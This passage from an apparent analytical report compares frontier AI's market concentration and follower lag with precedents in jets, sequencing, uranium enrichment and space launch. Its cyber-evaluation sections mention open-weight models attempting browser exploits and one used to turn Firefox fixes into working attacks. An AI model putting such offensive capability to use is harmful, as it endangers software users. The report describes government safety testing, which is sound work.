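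A few cases can still disprove a universal claim. Advanced chips, for example, refute the idea that falling unit costs always let in more producers. Geddes also thinks such studies help work out in detail how something happened and suggest causes to test elsewhere. Evidence from within a case can be much stronger than a comparison between cases. For example, Bresnahan and Greenstein studied one industry but compared the customers who held back with those who kept buying mainframes.

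### Passenger jets

Large passenger jets are a useful check because they are expensive to develop but their price never collapsed. Airbus and Boeing make nearly all of them. Airbus (2026) reported 793 deliveries in 2025, and Boeing (2026) reported 600, including some freighters. If these two companies were the whole market, its Herfindahl–Hirschman Index would be about 5,100, close to what TSMC's share alone contributes to the index for contract chipmaking.

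Airlines cannot easily get more jets. Airbus ended 2025 with unfilled orders for 8,754 aircraft, about eleven years of deliveries at that year's rate. It delivered 621 in the first ten months of 2026, according to Orient Aviation's *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October* (2026). It needed to deliver a record 160 in December to meet its 2026 target of 870, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026).

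A long queue should attract competitors, and China has been trying to supply one. Its state-owned manufacturer, COMAC, delivered its first C919, a rival to the Airbus A320, in December 2022. By the end of September 2026 it had delivered 43, according to Global Times' *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level* (2026), while Airbus delivered more jets than that in October alone.

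COMAC's deliveries then fell by 35 per cent in 2026. CAPA's *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?* links the fall to trade tensions that restricted COMAC's access to Western engines and avionics. Chinese airlines could keep COMAC's factories busy without foreign customers, as Starlink does for SpaceX. But CAPA notes that customers abroad also judge reliability, maintenance and the supply of spare parts, and replacing foreign components with Chinese ones could make those customers harder to persuade.

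Foreign sales also need approval from safety regulators. European officials have test-flown the C919 in Shanghai as part of their checks. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) reports a claim that Airbus deliveries in China had stalled because Europe was slow to approve the C919.

Jets fit the pattern of high starting costs and few producers, though one government-backed newcomer succeeded. European governments backed Airbus from 1970, but it did not deliver more jets than Boeing until 2003, and the market ended up with two main producers. The Canadian company Bombardier started with smaller aircraft and did less well. Its C Series jet now belongs to Airbus, which sells it as the A220.

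### Genome sequencing

The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen far faster than the cost of reaching orbit. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* puts it at about $95 million in 2001 and around $500 in 2022, a roughly 190,000-fold drop. The decline sped up sharply in 2008, when a new generation of machines arrived. The figures come from NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, and cover only the sequencing centres it funds, so a hospital or company may pay a different price.

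The use of genome sequencing has spread enormously, but the manufacture of sequencing machines has not. The American company Illumina had about 80 per cent of the world market in October 2022, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *This genome sequencing machine can decode a person's genetic code* (2022). That is about the same as SpaceX's share of the mass reaching orbit, and it adds 6,400 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index. Illumina's share may have changed since, because cheaper competitors have arrived. Biocompare's *Next Generation Sequencing Technology Update* puts the cost of a genome at $200 on Illumina's machines and, since 2025, $80 on those of the newer company Ultima Genomics.

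The lowest prices for genome sequencing depend on volume. Ultima's machine can read more than 30,000 genomes a year, according to synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), so a hospital that needed 300 would use about 1 per cent of its capacity. The hospital would do better to send its samples to a shared centre, as chip designers send their work to TSMC.

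Sequencing fits the split between users and producers, but it is evidence against the idea that the size of the initial investment determines how many producers there are. Designing a sequencing machine costs far less than building a chip factory, and a start-up managed it, yet Illumina held most of the market for years. Laboratories have built their procedures around Illumina's machines and chemistry, and switching requires them to check that new results match the old ones. If most of them stay with Illumina while Ultima charges less than half as much per genome, the work of switching will probably be the reason, as it was for IBM's customers.

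## How concentrated is frontier AI, and how fast do followers catch up?

As with genome sequencing, a huge number of people use frontier AI but very few companies can make it. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies. On 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models over time, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

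Many more developers are close behind. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leaders with dozens of strong Chinese developers. The best known are Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). Many of their best models are open-weight, meaning anyone may download and run the trained parameters. The American leaders sell access to closed models and keep the parameters private, though Amazon published an open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December.

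Computing power is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip used as a standard unit of computing power. It puts Google DeepMind between 1 million and 2.5 million, Anthropic well behind OpenAI, and SpaceXAI probably fifth. Anthropic had the top-scoring public model a year later, so the ranking of models does not simply follow computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) say in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

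### What a frontier model costs

Training sets a model's parameters by running huge quantities of data through thousands of chips. The cost of the final run, which produces the released model, is the easiest to estimate. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues (2024) estimated it for 45 models, each among the ten that used the most training computation when it came out. The estimated cost, which combines electricity with hardware depreciation during the run, grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

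As a check, Cottier and colleagues priced the same training runs at cloud rental rates. By this method, costs grew by a factor of 2.6 a year but were about twice as high on average. They expected it to overestimate costs, because developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals. The growth rate is therefore much more certain than the cost of any one model.

If the cost of the most expensive training run had grown 2.4 times a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it would have reached about 18 times GPT-4's cost by July 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's newest estimates, which show only a tenfold rise, to hundreds of millions of dollars, or about 2 times a year. Either the growth has slowed, or developers now publish too little for outsiders to spot the most expensive runs.

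Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, so total spending is a better guide to the cost of staying at the frontier. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that this spending grew fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. But these totals also cover serving customers, so they overstate the cost of building a model.

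Much of the money goes to data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one that draws a gigawatt of power costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers make up 60 per cent of the total cost of owning it and go out of date much sooner than the building does.

### Who pays

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the largest developers are planning projects that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits and perhaps more than investors would give them directly. It still concludes, from a study of Anthropic, that financing is unlikely to be the next limit on the growth of AI computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, so other companies pay for the data centres up front and the developers repay them over several years.

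Large cloud companies therefore bear a lot of the initial cost. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts their capital spending at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 11 per cent from the previous quarter, and projects $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion in 2027. In June Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. If it did, they now have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep spending at that pace.

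Developers have also started selling shares to the public. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 was the largest ever, at about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported. That would pay for roughly two one-gigawatt data centres.

Chinese developers have far less money. The six leading firms' AI revenue is about 10 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, according to Epoch AI. Z.ai earned $105 million in revenue in 2025. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, which had risen to about $65 billion by July, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If that value holds, Z.ai can raise much more money than would be expected for a company with its revenue.

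Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that concentration is built into AI development that relies mainly on more computing power and data to improve models. This approach favours developers who already have both, and their early investments make later ones easier. The spending figures support this argument, but they do not explain how companies with a tenth of the leaders' revenue have stayed within a year of them.

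### Why capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

Both can happen at once because the access effect makes a given capability cheaper for followers, while the performance effect lets the biggest spenders reach more advanced capabilities. Efficiency improves because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021. From 2012 to 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates make a fixed result about 3.6 times cheaper each year. The figure for language models is similar. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match it for a tenth of the price, which implies that the cost fell by a factor of about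 3.2 a year.

Real developers do not all benefit equally. The biggest have raised their spending faster than the rest and can keep their best methods secret, which widens the gap. But a leader that publishes its model's parameters lets everyone else use the model without paying to train it. A leader may keep its customers even after its technical advantage has shrunk, for example because it can spread its costs over more of them.

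### Calculating the lag

A short calculation shows how long the lag should be on these assumptions. Suppose the leader's spending grows *g* = 2.4 times a year and training efficiency improves *h* = 3 times a year. The leader's effective computing, meaning its spending multiplied by efficiency, then grows 7.2 times a year. If the leader always spends *r* times as much as a follower, the follower's lag in years is:

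lag = ln *r* / ln(*g* × *h*)

A follower that always spends a tenth as much as the leader lags by 2.303 / 1.974, or about 1.2 years. The next table gives each developer's effective computing, with the leader starting at 100.

| Year | Leader | Follower that always spends a tenth as much | Follower with a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 720 | 72 | 30 |
| 2 | 5,184 | 518 | 90 |
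| 3 | 37,325 | 3,732 | 270 |

A follower that keeps spending a tenth as much as the leader passes the leader's original level of 100 after about 1.2 years and stays 1.2 years behind. A follower with a fixed budget takes 2.1 years, because it improves only through efficiency gains. Each year it makes as much progress as the leader makes in 0.56 years (ln *g* / ln(*g* × *h*)), so it falls a further 0.44 years behind.

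Newer spending figures change the result only moderately. The table below keeps *h* at 3 and adds a follower that spends 1/23 as much as the leader, which is roughly Z.ai's position. Denain and Wu report that Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing from mid-2024 to mid-2025, compared with OpenAI's roughly $5 billion in 2024.

| Growth in leader's spending | Basis | Lag at a tenth of the spending | Lag at 1/23 of the spending | Extra lag each year on a fixed budget |
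|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times a year | Final runs since GPT-4, from Poleg | 15 months | 21 months | 4.6 months |
| 2.4 times | Final runs, from Cottier and colleagues | 14 months | 19 months | 5.3 months |
| 3 times | OpenAI's computing bill, from Epoch AI | 13 months | 17 months | 6 months |
| 4 times | Anthropic's computing bill, from Epoch AI | 11 months | 15 months | 6.7 months |

The lag shortens as the leader speeds up because a faster leader passed the follower's current level more recently, but the follower still has only a tenth or a twenty-third of the leader's effective computing. Faster efficiency improvement would also shorten the lags. With *h* at 5, the 13 months in the third row would be 10.

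The calculation assumes that leader and follower have the same methods, so that a dollar goes equally far for both.

### Measured lags

The best open-weight models are three to eight months behind the best closed ones on tests, though researchers measure the lag in different ways. Raschka measures it from the day a public closed model first matched the open model's score. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on 4 November 2026. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown by a day each day to 93 days.

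Epoch AI made a similar comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Open models lagged by an average of four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

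That rule favors open models. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rises to six months. The size of the gap suggests a similar lag. It averaged 8 points on the index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyberattacks against simulated networks and on smaller hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months on these tests, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later results, including one from a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

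| Date | Open-weight model | Test | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–May 2026 | The best on each day | Many subjects | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Many subjects | About 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Many subjects | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models in general | Furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
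| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Many subjects | 93 days | Raschka |
| 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Many subjects | 177 days | Raschka |

These figures show no clear trend. The lag on hacking narrowed in AISI's tests, while the lag on Epoch AI's general measure widened slightly. Since 2024, the flagship open models in Raschka's comparison have mostly been two to six months behind at release.

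Capabilities also reach ordinary computers quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

### Why followers do better than the calculation

The calculation puts a company with Z.ai's budget 15 to 21 months behind, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. With *g* and *h* both at 3, a six-month lag implies that the leader spends only three times as much. The leader's research computing budget was 23 times Z.ai's, so Z.ai appears to have gotten about eight times as much from each dollar. The comparison is rough because the budget figures are from at least a year before GLM-5.2 came out, and Z.ai has probably grown since.

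Estimates of training computation show the same pattern. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about a ninth to a twelfth as much computation as OpenAI's GPT-5, and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150 less than six months later. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, a reduction that large would take about two years. But Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's training computation speculative.

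The most likely reason is that followers learn from leaders, so the two do not start from the same methods. Denain and Wu describe several ways this happens. Ideas spread through publications and rumours, and a rival can study how a model behaves to work out how its developer built it. Followers can also skip many of the leader's experiments, so comparing total research budgets overstates how much they need to spend.

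Followers can also train their models on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says MiniMax, another Chinese developer, collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Distillation is much cheaper than original research, but it requires access to the leader's model, which the leader can restrict.

### What the tests can miss

Open-weight models probably lag by more than public tests suggest. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers put more effort into raising public test scores. CAISI's software engineering results are a good example.

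| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75% | 81% | 6 points |
| PortBench (not public) | 42% | 78% | 36 points |

PortBench, in which models rewrite a program in another language, may also be harder, so training for the public test may not explain all of the difference. Easy tests also hide gaps between models. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both scored 95 per cent or more on CAISI's three mathematics tests, so even a much better model could score only slightly higher.

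Closed developers also hold some models back for safety or commercial reasons. Public comparisons use a closed model's release date, so they leave out any time the developer had already spent with a stronger unreleased model.

Some features of the tests work against open models. AISI did not tune its set-up for them and thinks its results slightly underestimate what they can do. Testers who rely on an outside hosting company may get a worse version of a model than its developer intended. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. In its capability tests, CAISI also switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison is with versions that ordinary customers cannot buy.

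The open models were also cheaper in AISI's tests, where one attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A user with a small budget can therefore make more attempts with the open models, which may make up for some of the difference in skill.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to expressing the gap as a single number because it hides which capabilities the models have. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind by Raschka's measure when its parameters came out in July 2026. The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models at hacking. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious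 outcome. The best closed models did so about 20 times, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

That advantage may not have lasted long. By late October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The two tests used different browsers and methods, so they do not show exactly how far open models had come in three months.

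### Chips and export rules

Followers can copy ideas more easily than they can get chips. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design others. TSMC makes most of the non-Chinese ones. The chips also need fast memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Memory accounted for 63 per cent of the cost of AI chip components by May 2026, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

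The biggest chip buyers are the large cloud and internet companies, and the leading AI developers use a growing amount of the supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in the year to November 2026, while OpenAI's spending on computing was growing 3 times a year and Anthropic's 4 times. Unless the two companies are paying much more for each chip, their share of the world's computing is rising. Once they use most of the supply, their computing can grow only as fast as chip production.

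American export rules limit the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips by renting time in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Moonshot's major releases usually come about six months apart. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the company expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The US rule may not cut off all of it, since the government can still grant licences.

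A longer interval between releases matters because an open model falls further behind the frontier until a better one replaces it. Suppose Moonshot were the only open-weight developer and each major release came out two months behind the frontier. With a release every six months, the lag would average five months. With a release every 12 months, it would average eight months and reach 14 just before the next release. In practice, other Chinese developers release open models in between, and Moonshot's smaller updates come more often. It released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in November.

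American developers are also trying to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both measures as attacks on methods those companies have long relied on. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. That is plausible, because a developer that could not add computing power would, like the fixed-budget follower, fall about half a year further behind each year. Without distillation, it would also have to do more of its own research. But a licence rule does not stop Chinese developers from using Huawei's chips or learning from published research.

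Washington has also restricted access to the models themselves. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone until 1 July. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to keep such models as a fallback. They warn that relying on them is politically riskier than many people assume, and most of the best ones are Chinese.

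## Which of the precedents fit frontier AI, and where do they fail?

The history of computing suggests that cheap AI models will eventually take over much of the leaders' work. Uranium enrichment suggests that few will build frontier models even if the cost falls, and space launch suggests that the leader will pull further ahead. There is current evidence for all three, partly because the AI industry is young and still developing in several directions at once.

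### Computing and the cheap model

People first used small computers for tasks that mainframes did not serve. Small computers improved quickly because manufacturers sold so many of them, and they then took over some of the mainframes' work. If AI follows the same course, cheap models will spread first among people whom the leading developers hardly serve, and later do the jobs that companies now pay those developers for.

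Both steps have begun. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, in places where they have no signal and so can't reach a frontier model in a data centre. For existing work, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. A start-up called Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

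Use of open-weight models has grown very fast in 2026. A study by Nagle and Yue, summarised by MIT Sloan, covers OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between many companies' models. From May to September 2025, closed models had close to 80 per cent of its tokens (the fragments of text by which companies measure use) and nearly 96 per cent of its revenue. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, and heise online (2026) report the most recent figures from Vercel, a cloud company that runs a similar gateway. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) gives figures for large firms that use the data company Databricks.

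| Service | Date | Open-weight share of tokens | Share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | About 20% | About 4% | MIT Sloan |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | Nearly 9% | Vercel |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% | Vaughan-Nichols |
| Vercel | October 2026 | Over 70% | Not given | heise online |
| Databricks | July 2026 | 7.3% | Not given | Blake |
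| Databricks | November 2026 | 30.9% | Not given | Blake |

Use has shifted away from the leading closed models only recently. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025, 62 per cent a year later, and only 23 per cent in July 2026. Use of these models still grew nearly 40-fold over those eighteen months, but use of all other models, mostly open-weight, grew more than 200-fold. IBM similarly lost share without losing business as the computer industry grew.

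These figures probably exaggerate how far the whole market has moved. Gateways attract people who want to switch models, and OpenRouter handles only about 1 per cent of the world's spending on running AI models. Databricks compares only the models it hosts, so its figures leave out requests its customers send to an outside provider. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise".

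Open-weight models are also a poor match for the small computer, because many of them are enormous. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and few organisations could run it on their own machines. The closest equivalent of a personal computer is a model with a few billion parameters. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share to bigger open ones. But people often run small models on their own hardware, which OpenRouter's data doesn't cover, so total use of them may have grown.

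Defenders of the leaders reply that demand may keep moving to the strongest model, and spending data support them. According to Vercel's August figures, customers paid nearly eight times as much per token for closed models as for open ones, about the same ratio as on OpenRouter a year earlier. By August 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

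The leaders also sell cheap models. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) compares the best model at each budget, from 1 per cent of the cost of a task with GPT-5 to three times that cost. An open-weight model was the best choice at 41 per cent of these budgets in June, but at only 3 per cent by the end of October. IBM also sold personal computers, but Intel and Microsoft owned the key parts, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI own their small models outright.

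Village's result seems hard to reconcile with Vercel's, since open-weight models' share of Vercel's tokens passed 70 per cent in the same month. Price may explain much of the difference. The open models that were still good value in October were all in the cheaper half of the range, where each dollar buys the most tokens.

Customers also pay for more than a model's ability. Taboga points out that they usually buy a complete service, including tools, search, security and a company they can hold liable, none of which comes with a file of parameters. A Mozilla survey found that developers put open models into real products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on poor tooling. Closed-model companies share these advantages in sales and service with IBM, but the advantages may not hold customers as firmly as mainframe software did. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams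 are moving to new models* that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks.

Easy switching helps whichever company has the best offer at the time, including the leader, so the computing argument depends mainly on whether customers' work stops getting harder. A company's payroll was much the same job in 1990 as in 1970, which gave small computers time to become capable of it. AI users, however, have been handing over longer jobs as the models improve. Mozilla estimated in September that open and closed models could both handle tasks that take a person up to eight hours, but only closed models could handle tasks of eight to 12 hours. It put open models about four months behind. If longer tasks keep being worth more, the leaders can lose the easier work every few months and still earn most of the revenue.

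### Enrichment and the cheaper method

The gas centrifuge removed most of the financial barrier to enriching uranium, but controls and a lack of motive kept the number of builders small. The same could happen in AI if someone finds a far cheaper way to train models while governments restrict chips and most countries are content to buy AI from others.

The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to have found such a method in January 2025. It put the computing cost of R1 at about $5.6 million for the base model and $294,000 for a later stage of training. Outside estimates for other leading models of the period ran from $79 million for GPT-4 to $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Taboga notes that DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and experiments, and that later analyses raised doubts about it. Investors still took the low figure as a sign that AI would need fewer chips, and Nvidia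 lost 17 per cent of its value between 24 and 27 January.

Nvidia's quarterly revenue then rose from $44 billion to $82 billion over the following year. Cheaper AI led people to use more of it, whereas reactors need about the same amount of enriched uranium whatever it costs. The next Chinese model to unsettle the markets, Kimi K3 in July 2026, was not especially cheap. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, compared with $2.19 for DeepSeek R1. Share prices fell most sharply at other Chinese AI developers, with Z.ai down 35 per cent. Other news moved prices on the same days, so these movements are weak evidence of what investors thought about either model.

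A cheaper method also helps a follower less in AI than in enrichment, because the best AI models keep improving. A bomb made with a 1960s centrifuge would be as destructive as one made with today's, so a country that masters the old machine has what it wanted. A company that can cheaply train last year's best model has a product that is already losing customers. The enrichment precedent therefore fits dangerous capabilities better than it fits the AI business. If a certain level of AI capability is enough to attack a power grid, the danger depends on how many people can reach that level, however far ahead the leader is.

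Chips are the natural place for controls because so few companies make them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield proposes an international agency to inspect AI developers and a treaty under which only countries that accept its rules could import the best chips. But the proposal depends on better models continuing to need more computing power. Belfield accepts that big improvements in algorithms, or ways to train a model across many scattered computers, would make it much less attractive. Centrifuges caused a roughly similar problem for nuclear controls, because regulators could no longer rely on looking for giant buildings.

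Chip controls may even have encouraged cheaper methods, since some commentators credit DeepSeek's efficiency partly to the need to make do with less computing power. The controls are more effective at limiting followers' ability to serve customers. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand. An AI company needs more chips for every customer it adds, whereas a country that wants a few bombs needs only a limited amount of uranium.

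Controls on the models themselves are much weaker. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

The main reply to the enrichment argument is that the motive to enter is stronger in AI. At the 2010 price, enriching a year's fuel for about 400 large reactors, roughly the world's total, would cost less than $8 billion. Anthropic alone takes in more than eight times that. Few countries gave up much by staying out of enrichment, but any company that could match the leading AI models would have a huge market to enter. No treaty discourages governments from building their own models either, and some do so for reasons other than profit. In Switzerland, for example, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published everything, including the data.

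Buying access to frontier AI may still be good enough for most countries, as buying reactor fuel is, as long as they trust the sellers. When the United States stopped taking new enrichment orders in the mid-1970s, other countries had more reason to build their own plants. Foreign customers had a similar reason to want an alternative in June 2026, when a US licensing order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models for everyone.

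Frontier AI already resembles uranium enrichment more closely when measured by country than by company. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chains, counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, of which Chinese organisations made 79 and American ones 68. The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index of concentration was only about 490 by developer, the same as for twenty equal firms, but the Chinese and American shares alone put it above 4,000 by country. The study gives a country figure of 5,539 for 2026, based on only 23 models. Counting releases also gives a little-used model the same weight as a widely used one, so the low score by developer is weak evidence about who earns the money.

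### What nuclear analogies are good for

Many writers have used nuclear history to think about AI, usually to propose ways of governing it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works. They cover the early years of nuclear research, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

The works Hatz reviews agree on many of the differences between nuclear technology and AI. Nuclear material is physical, while AI is software that is hard to see and changes quickly. States controlled nuclear technology from the start, but private companies lead in AI. Governments also lack a shared view of AI's dangers like the one that formed about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Several writers still treat advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium, because they are physical, scarce and come from few suppliers. But chips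 give off no radiation for inspectors to detect.

Hatz thinks the nuclear analogy is useful even where AI differs from nuclear technology, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. It can also help people avoid repeating mistakes such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve an American monopoly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty is unlikely until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint.

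Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. The philosopher Toby Ord argues from this that an AI developer with equally strict secrecy would still have rivals close behind.

The review's favourable verdict is partly due to how Hatz chose the works. Hatz included only works that draw on nuclear history and make recommendations for AI, which left out any author who had considered the comparison and dropped it. Hatz also notes that writers have shifted their attention from the 1940s to later treaties and inspections as AI has developed, and that the most relevant period may change faster than researchers can study it.

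In predicting who will build AI, the nuclear analogy is most useful for explaining why capable countries might choose not to. Some countries that could have built nuclear programs held back because they feared war, depended on an ally or found small plants uneconomic. So far, only dependence on an ally has much of a parallel in AI.

### Launch and the leader's own volume

SpaceX's own satellites filled its rockets, and frequent flights made each launch cheaper and more reliable. An AI leader might benefit from a similar cycle, in which revenue pays for more computing power, which produces better models that bring in more revenue. The developer can also use its own models to build the next ones, which is a form of captive demand.

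Moonshot's revenue was running at about $300 million a year in June 2026, less than a two-hundredth of Anthropic's rate in August. But the cycle will slow if chip production becomes the limit. Epoch AI thinks speeding up production would take dramatic economic changes, because the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

AI's growing role in AI research could matter more than revenue. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work, so it does not mean the company needed 26 per cent fewer hours.

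A rough calculation shows how much this could widen the lead. Suppose the work that AI leads takes no time at all, which is generous. If AI leads a share *s* of the research, the whole gets done *k* times as fast:

*k* = 1 / (1 − *s*)

As in the earlier calculation of follower lag, suppose that both companies triple their spending each year and that training efficiency normally triples too. If only the leader has AI's help, its efficiency grows by a factor of 3ᵏ each year. The follower then makes as much progress in a year as the leader makes in 2 / (1 + *k*) years.

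| Share of research led by AI | Speed of the leader's research | Extra lag for the follower each year |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 1.8 months |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 months |
| 75% | 4 times | 7.2 months |

At 26 per cent, the follower loses less than two months a year. At 75 per cent, it falls behind faster than the fixed-budget followers described earlier, even though it spends more every year. The real effect of a given share is probably smaller, because experiments also need computing time, which faster programming can't supply. But the table could understate the effect if AI has better ideas than the researchers as well as working faster.

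Followers can also use AI to help them, though with a delay. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so a company using six-month-old models would be only at the start of that rise. It could rent a better model instead, unless the seller refused. Rocket makers don't have this option, because a Falcon 9 can't help them build a rival rocket.

The lead does not seem to have widened yet. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by 64 days at release, slightly less than the 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. But AI's share of research was tiny until this year, so a wider gap may not have had time to appear.

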